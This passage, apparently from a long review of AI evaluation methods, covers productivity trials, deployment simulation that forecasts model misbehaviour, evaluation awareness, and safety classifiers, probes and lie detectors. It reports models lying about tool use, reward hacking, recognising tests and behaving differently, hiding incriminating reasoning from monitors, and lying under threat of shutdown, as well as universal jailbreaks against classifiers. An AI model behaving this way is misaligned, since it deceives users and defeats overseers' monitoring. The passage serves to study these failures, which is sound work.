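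METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because developers withheld the work where AI was most useful. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

METR thought that only a minority of tasks were missing, which would limit the bias. But even a few missing tasks can cause a large bias if they are long ones. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that take two hours each without AI and 4% less with it, and withholds one task that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. The trial would measure a saving of 4%. Over all eleven tasks, AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47%.

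Other problems make the results even harder to interpret. METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Those who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. All the tasks were real work, but as the tools improved, the tasks developers were willing to submit became less representative of their usual work.

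### Grading by people who know the work

Automated tests cannot score most reports or research papers, so benchmarks for this kind of work often need human graders. OpenAI recommends the approach of its GDPval benchmark, in which experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. Private tasks reduce contamination, and a reviewer can accept a good answer that the task's author did not think of. But someone still has to write down what each task requires, whereas in ordinary work, figuring that out is often part of the job. METR suspects that scores on a variant called GDPval-AA also overstate how useful models are in practice.

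Human grades depend on who does the grading. When several people scored the same patches to METR's code, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while the contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Reviewers who know a project well seem to give more consistent grades, even if they are harder to recruit.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review NeurIPS submissions.

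The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to repair only one bug in the software that ran the agents. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both projects would have counted as successes on a benchmark that scored only the engineering.

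The agents failed because they made poor decisions about what to investigate and when to stop. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

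The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But blind review is imperfect too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably still have rejected the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

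The rejections do not show that agents contribute little to AI research. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of such tasks and how much depends on open-ended questions.

### When benchmarks understate use

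A benchmark usually gives an agent one attempt, whereas a person using the agent can explain the task, point out mistakes and ask it to try again. Human developers also revise their patches after review. METR therefore did not conclude that the models in its study were incapable of writing patches that maintainers would merge, and thought better instructions would probably solve many of the problems.

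In METR's first study, none of the 15 patches was ready to merge, so the agent scored zero, but the patches might still have saved developers time. They needed an estimated 42 minutes of repairs on average, including those that had failed the tests, whereas the maintainers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do such tasks from scratch. If these estimates are right, a developer who repaired every patch would spend 46% less time. But the estimates are rough and leave out the time spent instructing the agent. The issues also came from METR's first trial, in which developers took longer when they used similar models, so savings of this size probably did not occur in practice.

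More recent evidence from merged code points to larger gains. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed 7,524 changes made to the code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

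Both results rest on assumptions about how much work the code represents. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken, and Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. If agents write more code than a person would for the same purpose, both results are probably too high. The results also come from projects at AI companies, whose staff may be unusually good at using agents.

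Another defence of benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even if the absolute scores are wrong, and the maintainers' judgements in METR's study give this some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 patches that passed the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, and the number that maintainers would merge also rose considerably. Claude 4 Opus had 60, but maintainers judged it hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because many of its additional passes had poor code quality. GPT-5 had 61, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A large difference in test results was therefore a better guide to what maintainers would accept than a difference of a few patches.

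It is less clear whether automatic scores exaggerate the pace of improvement. Across the five models, merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

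## Predicting a model's misbehaviour after release

Benchmarks rarely contain requests in the proportions that users make them, so they are a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026. The method takes its mix of requests from conversations with an earlier model.

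### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
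4. For each kind of misbehaviour already on the list, a language model acts as grader and marks every new reply. The share of replies it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders mark GPT-5.4's replies to its actual users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Replacing only one reply does not show how users would have responded to the new model. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

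The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

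The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts after the release, on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The simplest forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with an existing OpenAI test, Challenging Prompts, a set of messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 cases across the three new models. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better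 than chance.

Developers can't know before a release which rates will change 1.5-fold, so they need to know how reliable the simulation's forecasts of large changes are. According to the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. This is encouraging, but 12 cases from three releases is a small sample.

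Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
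| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of 1.5-fold across all three releases. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low.

Williams and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some categories are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast instead.

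Simulation did not clearly outperform the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. Three categories largely determined the result. Simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and a further loss on calculator hacking put it behind.

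Simulation was closer to the actual rate than the unchanged rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours simulation, because selecting those categories guarantees that the unchanged rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold. But developers want a test before release to warn them of changes, and always assuming no change would never give them a warning.

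The audit in step 3 has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated replies would have found it before the release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these deployments, and it was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit finds rarer problems.

### Real prompts that are not representative

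The results of 12 out of 13 and 7 out of 13 compare a random sample of real users' messages with a selection of difficult ones, also from real users. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* presented the method as using real conversations instead of synthetic test prompts. Williams and colleagues did not test how well synthetic prompts would have forecast the same rates.

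The selected prompts misrepresented the model's behaviour in several ways, most obviously in how often it gave unsafe replies. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, about 330 times the rate in actual use. Williams and colleagues tried to correct for this by fitting a curve for each category to convert test results into rates in actual use, but each curve was based on only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the curve predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

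Even so, the evidence that simulation forecasts these rates better is modest. Its forecasts were closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers found and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They say the result should not count as confirmatory.

Testing on prompts selected for difficulty can also give the wrong direction of change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such replies in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. This is probably because the prompts were chosen from those that older models failed on, so a new model can do worse on them even if it improves on everything else users ask.

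Extremism accounts for three of the six cases in which the difficult prompts missed a large change. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can fail because people ask GPT-5.4 different things from what they asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which GPT-5.4 runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages are then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the observed rate comes from the environment or from chance. In symbols,

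forecast / observed = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / observed).

The first factor measures the change in conversations, and the second measures the fidelity of the environment. If one is 2 and the other is 1/2, they cancel out and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no category would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, the change in conversations therefore accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves users, which they have since fixed. A good forecast thus required tools and settings that matched those in use, as well as genuine messages.

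Changes in conversations still matter. Within one deployment, the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. That figure covers only disallowed content, so it does not show that the simulation now reproduces calculator hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another, not with observed rates. If the simulation halves the rates of both models, the ratio between them is still correct.

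The system card also says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks. Until it carries them out, the GPT-5.4 study remains the strongest evidence for the method.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in use, or worse because it thinks that nothing is at stake. Either way, its behaviour in the test becomes a poor guide. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

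- They showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the whole exchange and asked whether it came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor looked for places in the model's written reasoning where it said that someone was testing its alignment.
- Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

| | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
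|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

A model is scheming when it covertly works towards a goal of its own, and reward hacking when it exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. By all three measures, the simulation was far closer to real use than these tests were.

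A model can recognise a test even when it is made from real material. The bugs in SWE-bench are real, but GPT-5.2 recognised it as a test every time. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also look like tests because they have similar features, as when users try out what a model can do or ask for help with homework.

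The 26.80% for scheming is an average over 15 very different tests. One test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the others, the model never mentioned a test. Not all staged scenarios provoke such remarks, though the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

The simulation produced slightly less awareness than real use, which may be another sign of an imperfect environment. A commenter on a forum post about the work, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, points out that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and thinks this explains the gap.

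### Independent measurements of awareness

Researchers outside OpenAI had already found that models can often identify tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

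*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The OpenAI figures above would correspond to a higher score, about 0.97, probably because the staged tests in that comparison were unusually easy to recognise.

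They also found that how test-like judges rate a transcript depends on which model wrote its replies. Judges from every family rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in the judges' scores for real conversations, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Deployment simulation also leaves another model's earlier replies in place. This may matter little when GPT-5.4 continues a conversation with GPT-5.2, but could matter more when the two models come from different companies.

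Asking a model directly shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Reading its reasoning can miss this awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the classifier may be detecting differences in format, so this result does not prove that the models concluded they were being tested.

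In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues separated two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, the environment and the task. They used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another. The tester receives a description of a scenario, then plays the user and makes up the results of the other model's tool calls. If the other model refuses or says that it is in a test, the tester can go back and try a different approach.

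Petri's made-up tools can be implausibly convenient, so Souly and colleagues built an environment that closely copies Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In it they ran ordinary coding tasks taken from their own institute's use of Claude Code. Given one simulated and one real transcript, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But all the models could tell the simulation from ordinary use more easily when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

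An artificial environment can therefore be convincing, while an unusual task may reveal the test even in realistic surroundings. Awareness was low in OpenAI's simulation, but replayed chats look like real use partly because they are mostly ordinary requests, which contain few of the dangerous situations that staged tests are meant to examine. Recognition remains a problem in those situations. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, after testing GPT-6 Astra, said the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" because its awareness of being tested was so high.

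### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat needs little more than the text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other computers. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the results of the tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex. To keep the results realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

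- the original conversation, so that it could repeat earlier results, including failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated versions of an exchange and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, so it could no longer tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still find differences.

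Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in use, which is good evidence that synthetic tool results can support a realistic forecast. But this is a favourable case, because the same model tends to make similar tool calls the second time, and the simulator can copy the original results. The simulator has to invent more results for a new model that approaches the task differently, and the developer may want to know about exactly that kind of change.

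### A public substitute for private conversations

Only the developer has the conversations this method needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat to find out whether outsiders could use them instead. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the publication of their chats. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

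Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from these old conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The rates span four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still learn a good deal about which problems are common and which are rare. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

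The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. People in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to do agentic work, so WildChat contains few conversations in which these failures could occur. The exact multiple means little, because a ratio can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, so it does not miss every failure that involves tools.

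WildChat was less useful for comparing models within a category. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would have the lower rate and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's conversations are real, but they come from a somewhat different population.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether it found anything misaligned in each reply. Published Petri scores were available for comparison for 11 of the models. The two rankings of these models had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs. Those figures imply that one model's rank differed by two places and two others' by one place each.

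This is surprising, because the two tests have little in common. Petri's conversations are entirely synthetic and test for severe problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, whereas the WildChat prompts are everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right.

One explanation is that everyday conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on public chats would help to predict severe risks too. The other is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much. Both tests would then measure the general quality of a model, and neither ranking would be much use for predicting severe misbehaviour. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for severe behaviour alone would help to decide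 between these explanations.

Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two tests. Newer models tended to do better on both, and any two measures that improve over time will rank old and new models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

The agreement is in how the models rank. A Petri score does not measure how often users will encounter a problem, because the tester model steers each conversation towards problems.

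### Graders and rare events

OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own models and used its own models as graders. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a GPT judge might favour OpenAI's models when comparing different companies' models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

A shared grader also makes forecasts look better than they are, because its mistakes appear in both the forecast and the measured rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5 replies per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags another 20. If the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises only from 25 to 30. A forecast of 30 would then count as perfect, although the developer would see a 20% increase when the behaviour had doubled.

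For misaligned behaviour, the graders also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see.

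Replaying ordinary traffic also reveals little about rare and severe events. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages this way. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Even a much larger replay would miss failures that depend on tasks the old model could not do, because users had not asked it to do them. OpenAI therefore continues to use difficult prompts and deliberate attacks alongside the simulation.

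## Safety classifiers and probes on constructed and real traffic

AI companies also add safety measures that detect rare but dangerous requests while the model is in use, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. These measures need testing too. A safety classifier is a separate model, often a smaller language model, that reads an exchange and scores how harmful it is. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends the exchange for a closer check.

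An activation probe does the same job without reading the text. For each token, a language model computes thousands of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no compute.

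Safety classifiers and probes both learn from labelled examples. Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that probes are almost always trained on synthetic data, because labelled conversations are scarce for the behaviour developers most want to catch.

### When harmful exchanges are rare

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.5% of harmless ones. Its precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

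| | Balanced test set | Use (1 in 10,000 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Harmful and flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless and flagged | 5 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 1.9% |

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, the classifier catches a share *t* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest,

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

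When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, *f* has to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless exchanges, for half of the flags to be right. A test with 1,000 harmless examples is far too small to measure such a rate, since it would usually produce no false alarms. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful exchanges are.

A precision of 1.9% may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it closes the user's account. The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless exchanges the tester uses.

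### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's replies:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests and replies of each kind.
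3. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples to make them more varied.
4. They trained the classifiers on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. They used no production traffic for this.

People paid to attack a prototype safety classifier spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The attacks alone could not have revealed this, because a classifier that refused everything would also have withstood them.

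An improved version of the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With them, the model refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them.

This version, which produced the 0.38-point figure, covered only chemical weapons, and the paid attackers never tried to break it. Their 3,000 hours of attacks were on a different system. A version with the prototype's wider list of forbidden topics wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

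The improved classifiers' false alarm rate also varied greatly among sets of harmless questions. They blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry questions from WildChat, 1.50% of those in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A random sample of traffic contains few questions as technical as GPQA's, so the average user would hardly notice the classifiers, but they might greatly hinder a research chemist.

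### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. They then reduced the compute required by using a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe.

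| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious breaches per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the previous system refused nearly twice as much as the exchange classifier, though differences in the traffic could explain part of the gap. Both production rates were below 0.1%. Because the thresholds made the two systems' refusal rates equal on WildChat, that dataset could not show which system would obstruct users less.

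Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system reduced refusals by 87%. That figure compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with a 2025 result of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and a classifier with a different constitution. Compared with the earlier system in the paper's table, the reduction is 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

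Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged over a month, though Anthropic also describes it as refusals of harmless queries. At that rate, if one query in 10,000 is harmful, at most one flag in five can be correct.

Production traffic provides little evidence of how many harmful exchanges a classifier misses, because nobody has labelled the ones it let through. That evidence has to come from deliberate attacks. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious breach. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if breaches occur independently. The final system is probably more robust, but this comparison doesn't prove it. The result also depends on who attacks. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak that made the two-stage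 cascade answer in as much detail as an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The compute a cascade uses also depends on the mix of requests. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second, which receives roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. If half the exchanges in a test set are attacks, and the first stage flags all of them and 10% of the rest, the figure rises to 0.33 + 0.55 = 0.88. On attacks alone it is 1.33, so a developer who tested the cascade only on attacks would conclude that it wastes compute. On production traffic, the final system's probe sends on about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic estimates that this system adds roughly 1% to compute for Claude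 Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

### Probes on longer prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts but also tested them on prompts that contained whole codebases.

| How the probe combines its scores for tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
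|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average ("attention") | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts because the ordinary text dilutes the harmful part. A harmful 50-token request makes up a tenth of a 500-token prompt but only one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. A weighted average gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant ones can still outweigh the request.

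Using only the highest scores causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a misleadingly high score. If one harmless token in a million gets such a score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Averaging over ten tokens at a time reduces the effect of these isolated errors without diluting a request longer than ten tokens.

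Training the attention probe on long prompts also reduced its misses on long attacks, to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A better design thus gave much of the benefit of more representative training data at far lower cost.

The long prompts were partly constructed. Kramár and colleagues took real coding questions, removed personal information, and added public code until the prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by inserting harmful requests into similar code. This tests length well, but a real attacker might spread a request through a document instead of stating it in one place. The ten-token probe still missed 26% of synthetic attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

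When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 harmless prompts for every attack, so this weighting counts a single missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm.

Synthetic data can also make a probe seem to generalize better than it does. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. Probes for harmful replies had an AUROC of 0.86 when all the conversations were synthetic but 0.75 on samples from existing datasets. For probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instructions, the figures were 0.80 and 0.59.

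### Lies on request and lies from training

Lie detectors face a similar problem, because the easiest lies to collect are those a tester tells the model to produce. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, first tested probes on models told to answer trivia questions falsely. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One behaved as if the user was a woman, using feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

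Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and guessing gives 0.5. On this measure, a probe trained on simple true and false statements fell from 0.85 on lies the model was asked to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. A probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, the first probe did little better than chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even in models that had not been trained to lie. The second scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused the drop in its score.

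Part of the first probe's problem was its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. A coding error in setting the threshold had also inflated an earlier result for this type of probe, that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After correcting the code, Cooney and colleagues got 73.2%.

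*Liars' Bench* (2025), which contains both requested and trained lies, reportedly found that lie detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Such detectors may fail because they learn from lies that the model itself would not tell. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by training language models to detect lies that the same models had told under pressure, such as choosing a bad chess move to avoid a threatened shutdown. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on more realistic lies did not solve the problem, although the pressure that produced them was still artificial.

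### Why testers still construct harmful examples

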